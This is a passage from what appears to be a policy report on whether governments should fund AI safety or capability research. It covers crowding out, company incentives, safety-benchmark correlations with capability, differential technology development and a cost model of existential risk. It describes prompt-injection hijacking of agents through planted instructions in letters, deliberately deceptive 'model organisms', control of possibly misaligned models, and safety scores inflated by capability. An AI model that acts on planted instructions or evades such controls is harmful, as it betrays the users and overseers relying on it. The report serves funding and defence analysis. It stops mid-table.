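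Crowding out is most likely when researchers or equipment are scarce, because public money then bids them away from someone else. In the defence data, public funding was associated with larger increases in the number of researchers than in their pay, which suggests that industries could find more of them. AI research is also limited by the supply of computing. Anthropic acknowledges in its stock market filing, as cited by Gan, that demand for compute has historically exceeded available capacity. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. A government that buys chips in such a market may be taking some that other buyers would have used.

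A grant to a developer for safety work can end up funding capability research, even if the developer spends all of it on safety experiments. The same filing describes Anthropic's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that the company directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Suppose a government pays a developer for a million hours of computing on safety experiments that the developer had planned to run anyway. The developer can run them, report them truthfully and use the million hours it saved to train its next model. To rule this out, the funder would need to know how much the developer had planned to spend on safety, and companies don't publish their safety spending.

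University grants avoid that problem but probably have less leverage. Moretti and colleagues found that public money for universities and government laboratories had no significant effect on companies' own research spending. The earlier studies they review, on public and private research spending, gave mixed results. University grants still pay for the university's research, so they can have high additionality without drawing in any private money.

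Crowding in isn't always welcome. If a public project leads companies to spend more on capability research, a finance ministry will probably see that as a success, but someone who thinks AI is already moving too fast will see it as a harm. For safety research, the danger is that developers will test their models less if a state institute tests them for free. The defence study can't be used to estimate how often that would happen, because a jet engine manufacturer doesn't usually save money when the state studies the harms of its engines.

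### The case for public capability research

Supporters of public research first argue that it raises economic growth. Military money helped produce computers, semiconductors, GPS and the internet, and companies that had no part in the original work built on all of them. Moretti and colleagues estimate that raising defence research spending by one percentage point of an industry's output (its value added) lifts annual productivity growth from 0.98% to 1.06%. They call the effect significant but not overwhelming. The rise of about a third in US defence research after the attacks of 11 September 2001 added only 0.005 percentage points to annual growth.

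People who support public funding for the sake of economic growth often argue that AI will make a country rich. That may well be true, but companies already have good reason to build AI that makes their customers richer, so a grant can't be credited with the benefits of AI in general. A grant adds something if it supports an idea that is too distant or too easy to copy for a company to fund, which isn't the case for a cheaper version of a commercial agent.

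The evidence for open science is somewhat better. When a government raised research funding in one country, companies in the same industry in comparable countries also spent more on research. When companies raised their own research spending, their foreign competitors did not spend more, and in some comparisons spent less. Moretti and colleagues suggest this may be because public funders require researchers to publish or fund more basic work. AI developers now have strong commercial reasons to keep their best methods secret, so an openly published training method could add something even if several companies already use a similar one privately.

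Many governments also want capability research to make them less dependent on foreign suppliers. Open publication fits poorly with that aim, because an openly published method helps every other country as much as the one that paid for it. The worry about dependence is still reasonable. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues warn in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that export restrictions could divide the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots". Astralis Foundation argues in *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals, that once AI systems do most intellectual work, a country without reliable access to the best ones will lack a relevant economy, working security services and sovereignty.

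Company spending is the main difficulty for this argument. A country that wanted its own frontier developer would have to keep up with companies that spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and a research council's grants would be tiny by comparison. Astralis itself expects the first systems that can automate AI research to come from the United States or China. It advises countries such as the UK, Japan and the Netherlands to use their existing strengths, including their places in the chip supply chain, their markets and their research talent. A government could also pay to adapt and run an open-weight model, which no foreign supplier can switch off. That would be useful insurance and would cost far less than developing a frontier model, but it would provide a weaker kind of independence, since such models are usually trained abroad.

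Training researchers is cheaper, and company spending doesn't undermine it much. Companies hire many people with doctorates but have less reason to train them, because a competitor can recruit them afterwards. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) proposes a US fellowship for early-career researchers at about $40 million a year, including money for small, fast grants that some of the fellows would run. Training more researchers also makes public projects less likely to take staff from private ones, though a doctorate takes years. Kraprayoon's fellows would work on the security and reliability of AI, but students can learn to train and analyse large models on either safety or capability projects, so the need for trained researchers is a reason to fund public research of either kind.

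Neglected languages and uses are probably the clearest case for public capability research. A language with 50,000 speakers offers a developer few customers and little text to train a model on. The same goes for a tool that reads the records of one country's land registry. Large company budgets hardly matter here because the market is too small. Company spending can still help indirectly, since general models sometimes become good at a neglected task without anyone aiming for it, so a funder should test the latest commercial models on the task before paying anyone to solve it.

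The last argument is that public research builds the state's own competence. Officials who have never trained a model will find it hard to judge whether a developer's objection to a rule is technical or commercial. Hands-on research gives a government people who can tell, and who might otherwise never work for it. A team can learn a good deal from small models, so this doesn't require frontier spending. It doesn't require much capability research either, because the staff of a state institute that evaluates models acquire much of the same knowledge. Astralis credits the UK with pioneering that kind of institute. Evaluators still benefit from some practical experience of improving models, because they have to know how much more a determined user could get out of one.

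### The case for public safety research

The usual argument for publicly funded safety research is that safety is a public good, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can be stopped from using it. A stable climate is the standard example. Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to AI safety. A company that pays for safety measures bears their whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to its competitors, other countries and people who never bought its product. Companies and governments are therefore tempted to wait for somebody else to pay.

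Not all results of safety research are public goods in this sense. If the university team publishes instructions for building its hijacking detector, any benefits office in the world can use them, whereas a supplier that develops the detector and rents it out can exclude anyone who doesn't pay. Blomquist and colleagues class goods that are restricted in this way, such as satellite networks, as club goods. Public funding that leads to a proprietary detector may still prevent a lot of fraud, but the public-good argument no longer justifies the spending.

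Spillovers alone are not a reason to favour safety over capability research, because capability ideas spread too. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Google's competitors built their businesses on it. Companies still fund capability research because customers pay for better models. Customers will also pay for safety that protects them, but hardly anyone pays to protect a stranger from a fraud committed with somebody else's model. Companies are most likely to spend too little on that kind of protection.

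Governments can also be tempted to wait for others to pay, but sometimes one of them gains enough to pay for everybody. Blomquist and colleagues borrow the term "privileged group" for actors with the resources and the motive to provide a public good regardless of what others contribute. A country that depends heavily on AI might fund evaluations for its own protection and publish the results. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations among the work that competing developers might find it in their own interest to share. Where that is true, a government may need to bring the companies together more than to pay them.

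*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that spillovers and high upfront costs probably leave exploratory safety research undersupplied, and that public grants remain essential. It adds that governments could also require developers to carry insurance. If the insurer were a mutual, owned by the developers it covers, the requirement would in effect force them into a joint venture on safety research. The companies that create the risk would then bear the cost. But this approach would work best for harms that an insurer can price, and it would leave the companies in charge of the research.

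Companies also have reasons not to look for certain harms. An internal study showing that a product is dangerous can become evidence of negligence in court or encourage new regulation. *Brainrot* (2026) searched leading US and Chinese developers' technical reports and model documentation from 2022 to 2025 for safety topics. Discrimination and hate speech appeared from the start, but the paper argues that the field overlooks deskilling and addiction. A keyword search of published documents can't detect private research, but the pattern is what one would expect from commercial motives, since companies lose customers when a chatbot insults them but keep customers who can't stop using it.

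Even when companies study harm, outsiders need a reason to believe the results. In expert interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a policy manager at a non-profit said that companies have "business incentives to give impression" that their models are extremely robust. A developer that designs its own evaluations can make them easy to pass, and a private tester who depends on the developer for work may be tempted to do the same. A publicly funded tester has less to lose from a bad result, though a government that hopes to attract the developer's next data centre still has some interest in a good one.

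The same interviews show that independent researchers are at a disadvantage, because companies have data from large-scale use and many of the best researchers, and outsiders often have neither. If a grant pays for a university team but doesn't obtain access to the company's system, the team may be independent but study the wrong thing.

### The objection that companies will do it themselves

Much safety work needs no public money because customers demand it. Kraprayoon accepts this and cites chatbots that give bad customer service and autonomous vehicles that crash. A benefits agency that loses money to planted instructions will complain to its supplier, which will work on the problem if it wants to keep the contract. On this view, public safety research mostly saves companies money.

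Kraprayoon replies that the market will still leave gaps in three areas. One is basic research on the unexpected abilities that models develop, which is expensive and brings little immediate return. Another is protecting AI infrastructure from attacks by foreign states. The third is the danger from interactions among many AI agents, where it may be unclear who is liable. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, a philanthropic funding programme, similarly says that companies have weaker incentives to do basic safety science than to improve products, especially when the benefits are widely spread or far off.

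The reply is much stronger for interacting agents than for the other two areas. If a foreign state steals a developer's model, the developer loses something worth billions, so it will pay for a lot of its own security, though perhaps less than a government would want. Companies have also published plenty of basic research on how their models work.

Companies may also have motives besides profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust with no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the directors. This structure makes it more plausible that Anthropic will fund safety work that isn't profitable, but it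 doesn't specify how much, and the duty to balance interests leaves the directors a lot of discretion.

A more awkward objection, from within the safety field, is that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods, according to Singapore AISI. Developers hadn't adopted those methods, so a new technique would have added nothing. The Consensus concludes that better methods need to be accompanied by stronger incentives and accountability. This weakens the case for funding new safeguards, but it strengthens the case for projects that get existing ones into use, provided research can remove the obstacle, such as doubt about false alarms. If a supplier hasn't installed a safeguard because nobody requires it to, the agency needs a rule or a contract clause instead of a grant.

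### What three companies published from 2022 to 2024

Companies' publications are a place to start looking for gaps in their research. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams collected papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI dated January 2022 to July 2024. They searched the companies' websites by hand, and searched a preprint server for papers that had safety terms in the title and a first author who worked at one of the three. They kept papers on building systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and assigned each of the 80 to the best fitting of 11 areas. The counts here come from the corrected version of September 2024, because a coding error caused an early version to miss some papers.

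Because companies don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also asked how each area would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. The table gives the counts and a summary of that analysis.

| Research area | Papers | What a company stands to gain or lose | Expected company effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | Makes models more helpful | Stays high |
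| Interpreting models' inner workings | 19 | Attracts talent, may lead to better models | Stays high |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Opens high-stakes markets | Stays high |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Satisfies regulators, supports claims of safety | Stays high |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 | May limit useful autonomy | Rises if systems start to show it |
| Honesty | 3 | Makes answers more reliable | Rises |
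| Safety by design | 2 | Distant benefit, perhaps less capable systems | Stays low |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Also helps with privacy law | Rises |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Bad publicity, legal liability | Stays low |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Hard to say who is to blame for failures | Stays low |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | Could allow riskier models to be deployed | Rises if outsiders show it works |

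The top four areas account for 69 of the 80 papers, and each leads to something companies can sell. Training on human feedback, which researchers developed partly as a safety technique, is the clearest example.

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to put little effort into three areas. In safety by design, researchers look for alternatives to today's methods of building AI, including ways to build systems that come with a mathematical proof that their risk is below some limit. Model organisms are small models that researchers make deceptive or otherwise dangerous to test whether safety techniques would work on them, much as biologists use mice. In work on interacting systems, researchers study failures that no single system would cause, such as two pricing programs learning to keep prices high together.

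The counts are less certain than they look. One company can shape a whole area, and Anthropic published most of the interpretability papers, perhaps more because of its history than its incentives. Companies may do more robustness research than they publish, because publishing a defence can help attackers. The count for interacting systems is zero partly because of the search terms. DeepMind had published a set of tests for cooperation among AI agents, but its title, *Melting Pot*, contained none of those terms. Incentives evidently don't decide everything, since researchers at Anthropic pioneered model organisms, the area where companies perhaps have the most to lose.

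The review is also more than two years old, and other funders have had time to start filling the gaps. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which Delaney and colleagues already noted, funds work on safety by design. Schmidt Sciences lists several projects on interacting AI agents and one on model organisms. How much public money adds depends on what philanthropists and companies would fund without it, so a public funder that took its priorities directly from the 2024 table could fund work that already has a sponsor.

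*Whose Safety?* provides a partial update. It covers 2,182 peer-reviewed safety papers from 2020 to 2025, but it draws on the whole field instead of three companies and uses different categories. Of these papers, 34.9% are on interpretability, 19.3% on attempts to break models' safeguards (red-teaming), and 18.2% on alignment training. Academics and companies seem to concentrate on similar subjects, so a public funder that simply supports the best proposals it receives may get more of what companies already publish. To fund neglected topics, it would have to ask for them by name.

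The less obvious gap is in the kind of evidence researchers collect. Almost 94% of the safety papers rely on automated measurements, usually a model's score on a benchmark. Audits and studies of people or of systems in real use are much rarer than in the literature on AI ethics. Delaney and colleagues can't say whether companies fill this gap, because their review excludes research on correcting deployed systems. Companies certainly monitor their own products, but a benefits office can't use findings they don't publish. It would therefore be worth paying for six months of published results from running a detector on the office's real mail, including false alarms, even if three suppliers already sell one.

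## Does paying for safety research also speed up capabilities?

Sometimes it does. If the hijacking detector works, the benefits office can trust its agent with more claims, other offices will want the same agent, and the supplier will have more money to train the next one. Such research is dual-use, meaning its results both reduce risk and increase capability, or help both defenders and attackers. Researchers have measured only part of the effect, and it varies a lot between projects.

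### Three ways it can happen

A safety method can make models more useful. The usual example is learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. According to a comment on the forum post *Some background for reasoning about dual use alignment*, the method was alignment work before profit-seeking researchers took it up, and it proved economically valuable. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model 100 times its size without this training. OpenAI used the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released later that year.

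Companies would probably have found the method anyway, since a model that ignores instructions is hard to sell. If so, safety researchers only made it available sooner, and only that speedup should count as a side effect of their work, just as a grant's benefits include only what would not have happened without it. Nobody knows whether the speedup was months or years.

A safer product can also go into wider use sooner. Suppose hijackers succeed with 10 letters in every 1,000, and the detector cuts that to 2. If the office then gives the agent ten times as many letters, successful hijackings rise from 10 to 20, even though the hijacking rate, which the project measures, has fallen by 80%. The office may still be right to expand, because many more claimants get a quick answer.

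Finally, a tool for defenders can also help attackers. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), a call for proposals from an AI company that releases open-weight models, gives the example of cyber skills, which can be used to patch software or break into it. The company suspects that some skills favour one side, such as detecting intrusions, which mostly helps defenders, and evading detection, which mostly helps attackers. It suggests training a model on defensive skills and measuring how much more it then helps each side. A good result could still mislead if training has only suppressed the model's attacking skills, because an attacker may be able to recover them.

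### Testing whether a safety score measures capability

A funder that wants to keep capability research out of its safety budget needs a way to tell the two apart by their results. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to do this for benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule. They checked whether more capable models automatically score better on safety benchmarks. On benchmarks where they do, a team can raise its safety score by using a bigger model and present the capability gain as safety progress.

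The method starts with a table of models and their scores on capability benchmarks. The table here is an invented example with five models and two benchmarks. The real one had 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks.

| Model | Knowledge test | Maths test | Capability score | Ethics quiz | Planted instructions ignored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | −1.0 | 52 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 10 | −1.5 | 55 | 75 |
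| C | 60 | 20 | −0.5 | 61 | 90 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 1.0 | 74 | 62 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 2.0 | 80 | 81 |

The capability tests can be put on the same scale by subtracting each test's average from a model's score and dividing by the test's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. Model A is 20 points below average on the knowledge test, where the standard deviation is 14.1, so it gets −1.41. It is average in maths, so it gets 0 there.

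The next step is to find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of test scores that varies most between models. With 12 tests, a computer has to work out the weights. With two tests that tend to rise together, the weights are always 0.71 each, so model A's capability score is 0.71 × (−1.41 + 0) = −1.0. The capability score accounts for 85% of the variation between models in the invented table and 71% in the real data for chat models.

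The last step is to compare the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

n is the number of models. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Only A and B swap places on the ethics quiz, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For planted instructions, the squared differences add up to 18, so the correlation is 0.1. A team could do well on the ethics quiz just by picking model E, but that model wouldn't give it the best protection against hijacking.

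Which correlations count as high is partly a matter of judgement. Ren and colleagues note that maths scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at about 0.82. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. The researchers treated any correlation below 0.40 as low.

### What the 2024 study found

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The table shows some results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that a higher score means a safer model.

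| What the benchmark tests | Name | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on long texts, for research on supervising stronger models | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of everyday moral rules | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
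| Refusing harmful requests despite trick prompts that people wrote | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

The negative figures matter most to a funder. More capable models gave users more flattering answers and contained more information about weapons, so waiting for better models would have made those problems worse.

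The figures also show that a benchmark's name reveals little about what it measures. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but ETHICS mostly tests whether a model knows the rules, while MACHIAVELLI tests how it behaves. The formula used to score a property can matter too. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, correlated at 0.96 with accuracy, while another, calibration error, correlated at only 0.20. The Brier score includes a term that equals p × (1 − p) when a model is right with probability p and its confidence is also p. That term is 0.24 for a model that is right 60% of the time and 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time. Lower is better, so the more accurate model gets the better score although both are perfectly calibrated.

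More capable models tend to score better on TruthfulQA, but these correlations don't show that research on truthfulness makes models more capable, which is the worry about safety grants. To test that, a team would have to apply its method to one model and measure safety and capability before and after. Ren and colleagues considered requiring researchers to always hold the model fixed, but concluded that such norms had been weak in practice and that it was better to choose benchmarks that don't track capability. They also left out areas without established benchmarks, such as transparency, so the study provides little evidence about much of fundamental safety research.

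If scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with general capability, the problem it measures may shrink without a grant. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will persist as models grow. This advice is sensible for a long research programme, but less so for an office that has to use today's model for the next three years.

### Newer models

The models that Ren and colleagues tested in *Safetywashing* are now outdated; Llama 3 70B was among the strongest. Benchmark labels have also changed since then. Ren and colleagues examined GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as a benchmark for scalable oversight and found a correlation with capability of 0.78. Two years later, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used GPQA as a measure of capability.

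Nobody has repeated the whole study on the leading models of late 2026, but several later studies cover parts of it. The broadest, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), compared how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after, which is decent evidence that the overlap wasn't limited to older models.

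Some of the agreement between benchmarks may come from how researchers score them. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks were more likely to rank models alike if both used an AI model as the judge than if both claimed to measure the same thing.

Wang and colleagues tested agents, which are closer to the one in the benefits office. They ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-nano both scored about 50% on GPQA, but among the answers the scorer could read, Llama resisted 31% of prompt injections and GPT-4.1-nano resisted 94%. On that evidence, an office can't expect a more capable model to be better protected against hijacking.

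In the same study, correlations changed with the scoring method and the number of models tested. In one benchmark, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. When Wang and colleagues scored correct judgements on both safe and unsafe records, the correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.71, but it fell to 0.16 when they scored only the safe ones. With seven models, there appeared to be a trade-off between two kinds of safety, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. The five models in the invented table would therefore be too few to prove anything.

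*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) studied eight agents that operate phones and also found that the correlation depended on the measure. General capability correlated at 0.91 with one measure and 0.24 with another. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous abilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of the models.

The most useful evidence on the disputed factuality project is *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures honesty separately from accuracy. Across 27 models, the amount of computing used in training correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and at −0.60 with honesty. Developers were already getting more accurate models by spending more on training, but not more honest ones, so safety funders have a much better reason to pay for work on honesty than for work on accuracy.

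### Funding protection ahead of danger

A project needn't be ruled out because it speeds up both safety and capabilities, but it may matter which it speeds up more. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) argue that funders and governments should consider advancing technologies that reduce a risk before those that raise it, and sometimes delaying the latter. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The peer-reviewed version of the 2022 paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach but makes much the same proposal.

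Suppose a grant brings forward a good defence against hijacking by 18 months and, as a side effect, brings forward more capable agents by two. The defence has still gained 16 months on the agents that need it. If the figures were the other way round, the project would make things worse even though every paper it produced was about safety. (Formal models of the balance between the two kinds of research build on this idea.)

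Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish several kinds of risk-reducing technology. A safety technology changes the risky technology, as when a developer trains the agent to ignore instructions in letters. A defensive technology, like the detector, reduces the harm without changing the risky technology. A substitute does the same job with less risk, which here might be an old-fashioned program that reads fixed boxes on a form and can't follow instructions.

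The approach works only if somebody can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. Their co-author Sandberg describes a failure of foresight in *Differential Technology Development*. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to make surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no use for the work and let him publish it, and American engineers used a translation in developing the stealth bomber. Grant panels will also miss some uses of the research they fund.

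Sandberg thinks foresight is easier when the risk comes from a technology's defining feature, when progress is gradual, or when the technology spreads slowly. He expects the approach to work less well for general-purpose technologies, because they have so many indirect effects. This is a serious problem for applying it to AI as a whole, but less serious for a detector built for a single task, which reduces harm more directly. Learning from human feedback was much harder to judge in advance, because it could improve almost anything a model did.

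Reliability is good in itself, so another objection is that it would be perverse to reject a more factual agent because it is also more useful. But that benefit alone doesn't mean the safety budget should pay for the work. The project can compete with other capability research for public funding, based on what the money would add.

### Safety as an aid to adoption

The 2026 Singapore Consensus treats the link between safety and wider use as an advantage. It argues that doubts about reliability and security are among the main obstacles to adopting AI agents, so research that removes those doubts helps innovation as well as protecting people. A finance ministry that sees safety spending as a brake on growth may find this persuasive.

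The Consensus does not estimate how much adoption the doubts prevent. It also reports that the use of agents rose sharply during 2025 and that they operated with more autonomy, so many buyers evidently adopted them despite the doubts. The claim that doubts hold back adoption is more plausible for hospitals and benefits offices, which answer to the public for their mistakes, than for a programmer trying an agent at home. Where it is true, suppliers have a commercial reason to pay for the research themselves, and a grant would mainly add independent evidence.

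People on both sides of this question often agree that safer agents will spread faster, but not on whether that is good. Wider use of an existing agent doesn't make the underlying model more capable, except through the revenue it brings the developer. One office's contract is trivial compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that the largest companies are spending this year. But a small grant for a general training method could in principle have a large effect, because every developer can copy the method.

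### Questions for a review panel

Applicants have a reason to describe capability work as safety research if that is what gets funded, and Ren and colleagues list grant applications among the causes of safetywashing. Expert rankings may not reveal the problem. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate areas of AI reliability and security research on importance and on how much progress $10 million could buy, but not on whether the work would speed up capabilities. The top-ranked area, which received very few ratings, was the study of how abilities emerge as models grow. Such research could alert governments to dangerous abilities and also help developers decide what to train next.

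A panel can put more specific questions to applicants.

| Question | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does a more capable model get a better safety score without your method? | Capability gains under a safety label | Methods that improve both; chance patterns in a small set of models |
| With the model held fixed, how much does your method change its safety and its scores on ordinary capability tests? | Direct side effects on capability | Later uses of the method by other developers |
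| What would a system score if it refused or flagged everything? | Measures that reward useless caution | Whether a good score means less harm in use |
| What will the adopter do more of if this works? | Growth in use that could cancel out the lower rate of harm | Sales to other buyers and what the supplier does with the revenue |
| How much does the result help an attacker as well as a defender? | Tools that favour attackers | Abilities that the model holds back until somebody retrains it |
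| Would a company do this anyway, and how soon? | Projects that add little safety or little speed | Companies' unpublished plans |

The question about refusing or flagging everything is worth asking. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program that always answered "unsafe" on the benchmark of agents' records would score 0.69 on the headline measure, higher than five of the 21 real models, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree.

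The fixed-model test is probably the best value, since a team with access to the model can run it in a pilot before asking for the full grant. The hijacking detector should pass easily because it sits outside the model and can't make the model better at maths. The factuality project would probably show gains in both safety and capability, and the panel would have to decide whether the extra safety is worth funding from this budget. No test result can settle that, but the applicants could make the decision easier by measuring honesty separately from accuracy.

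## Can the right balance be calculated?

A funder can calculate what it would have to believe for a given split between safety and capability research to be right. Those beliefs are mostly guesses, and small changes in them greatly change which split looks right.

### A worked calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that the world spends £100 billion a year on capability research and £1 billion on safety research, and that a government can add £100 million to one of them. The money would raise capability spending by 0.1% or safety spending by 10%.

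To turn those percentages into value, the government needs a rule for how results grow with spending. A common assumption is that they grow with the logarithm of spending, so that every doubling of a field's budget adds the same amount:

value of a field = weight × ln(spending)

Each field's weight measures how much a given percentage increase in its budget is worth to society. An extra £100 million adds ln(100.1 ÷ 100) = 0.0010 times the weight for capability research and ln(1.1 ÷ 1) = 0.0953 times the weight for safety research. Capability research should therefore get the money only if its weight is at least 95 times that of safety research. For a very small grant, the figure would be 100, the ratio of the two budgets.

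Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases and thinks its dangers are slight could defend a ratio of 100. The same formula implies that the best way to split a whole budget is in proportion to the weights. For example, a safety share of one third would be right if a 1% increase in capability research were worth twice as much as a 1% increase in safety research.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls the assumption a "law of logarithmic returns", in the loose sense in which Moore's law is a law. A field might have many unrelated problems, with about as many costing £1 million to solve as £10 million or £100 million. If the hard problems are worth no more than the easy ones, and researchers start with the easy ones, then each tenfold increase in spending buys about the same benefit. US drug approvals fit the pattern, since their yearly number stayed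 roughly level while spending on drug research grew exponentially.

Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the argument is weakest at the beginning and end of a field. It also doesn't cover fields in which one discovery is worth far more than the rest. AI safety is young, and alignment may depend on one discovery. Some evidence suggests that progress in young fields grows with the square root of spending. If both kinds of research followed the same square-root curve, a pound would go about 10 times as far in safety research, instead of 100.

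### Duplicated work, scarce projects and neglected fields

The calculation so far assumes that every pound pays for new and equally good research. The table uses invented figures to show what happens when that assumption fails in different ways. The last column shows how many times as large the weight of capability research must be to justify giving it the £100 million.

| Assumption | New research the money buys | Ratio needed |
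|---|---|---|
| Starting case | £100 million in either field | 95 |
| Companies would have done 80% of the capability work anyway | £20 million in capability | 477 |
| Companies would have done 80% of the safety work anyway | £20 million in safety | 20 |
| Half the safety money goes into higher pay for the same researchers | £50 million in safety | 49 |
| The extra safety projects are a tenth as good as the usual ones | £10 million in safety | 10 |
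| The last three together | £1 million in safety | 1 |

Safety research loses its whole advantage in the last row. Three moderately pessimistic assumptions are enough for this, and all three count only against safety research. It would be odd to be pessimistic only about safety research, because companies duplicate capability research too.

Some evidence supports the pay assumption. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found that US government research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, because the number of scientists changes slowly. Goolsbee estimated that ignoring this wage effect could make research spending look 30 to 50% more effective than it is. The defence study by Moretti and colleagues found larger increases in the number of researchers than in their pay, so the effect isn't the same everywhere. It should also shrink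 over time if better pay attracts people to the field.

Good projects don't seem scarce at today's budgets, but they could become scarce if budgets grew quickly. The Alignment Project, a grant programme run by the AI Security Institute with partners such as OpenAI and Microsoft, received more than 800 applications in its first round. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, from a total of £27 million. If those grants used up all the money, they averaged £450,000. At that average, another £10 million would pay for about 22 more grants, and 41 shortlisted applications were left unfunded. Another £100 million would pay for about 220, so the programme would have to fund many applications it hadn't shortlisted, unless it made its grants larger.

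The logarithmic curve already allows for some decline in quality as a field grows. A reviewer should apply a separate discount for weaker projects only where quality falls faster than the curve predicts; otherwise, the reviewer counts the same decline twice.

Narrow fields that companies ignore can be much better value than safety research in general, up to a point. Suppose the world spends £5 million a year on failures among interacting AI agents, and that this field has a fiftieth of the weight of safety research as a whole. An extra £5 million would double the field's funding and do 2.8 times as much good as it would across safety research in general. But giving the field all £100 million would do only about two thirds as much good as spreading the money across safety research, because most of it would arrive after the problems that are cheapest to solve were gone. On these figures, the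 government should add about £15 million to the field.

Neglected capability research, such as speech recognition for a language with few speakers, can pass the same test. A modest grant there could easily do more good than funding a tenth detector for hijacked agents.

### Jones's model of how much to spend

The weights in this calculation are entirely assumed. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to derive the value of safety from what governments already pay to save lives. Existential risk here means the chance that AI kills everyone.

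Jones starts with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts put the risk from AI at least that high. Jones suggests the comparison as a way to approach the calculation, without claiming that 4% was the right amount.

In the model, a typical person has an income y for a period of about ten years. The person spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. Survivors enjoy a future life worth V, which a factor β discounts because it comes later. The person chooses x to make this as large as possible:

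u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

u(c) is the satisfaction that consumption brings. At the best choice, the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as the last dollar consumed, and Jones rearranges that condition into the main equation:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × value of life

s is the share of income that goes to safety, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so the multiple is about 180. With a 1% risk and an η of 0.01, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

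For a fuller answer, Jones needs a curve for how the risk responds to money:

δ(x) = δ₀ × (1 − φ + φ × e^(−αx))

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of it that money can remove, and α measures how effective the money is. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, money can remove half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. Jones finds that people should then spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how the answer moves when one assumption changes.

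| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
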